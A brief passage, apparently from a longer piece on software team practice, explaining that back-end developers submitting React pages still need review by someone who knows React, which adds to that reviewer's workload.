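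That developer's general experience would still help with some checks, such as noticing that the page sends a customer's address to the wrong place. But the team still needs a reviewer who knows React to catch problems specific to it. If five back-end developers start submitting React pages, that reviewer has five more people's work to check.
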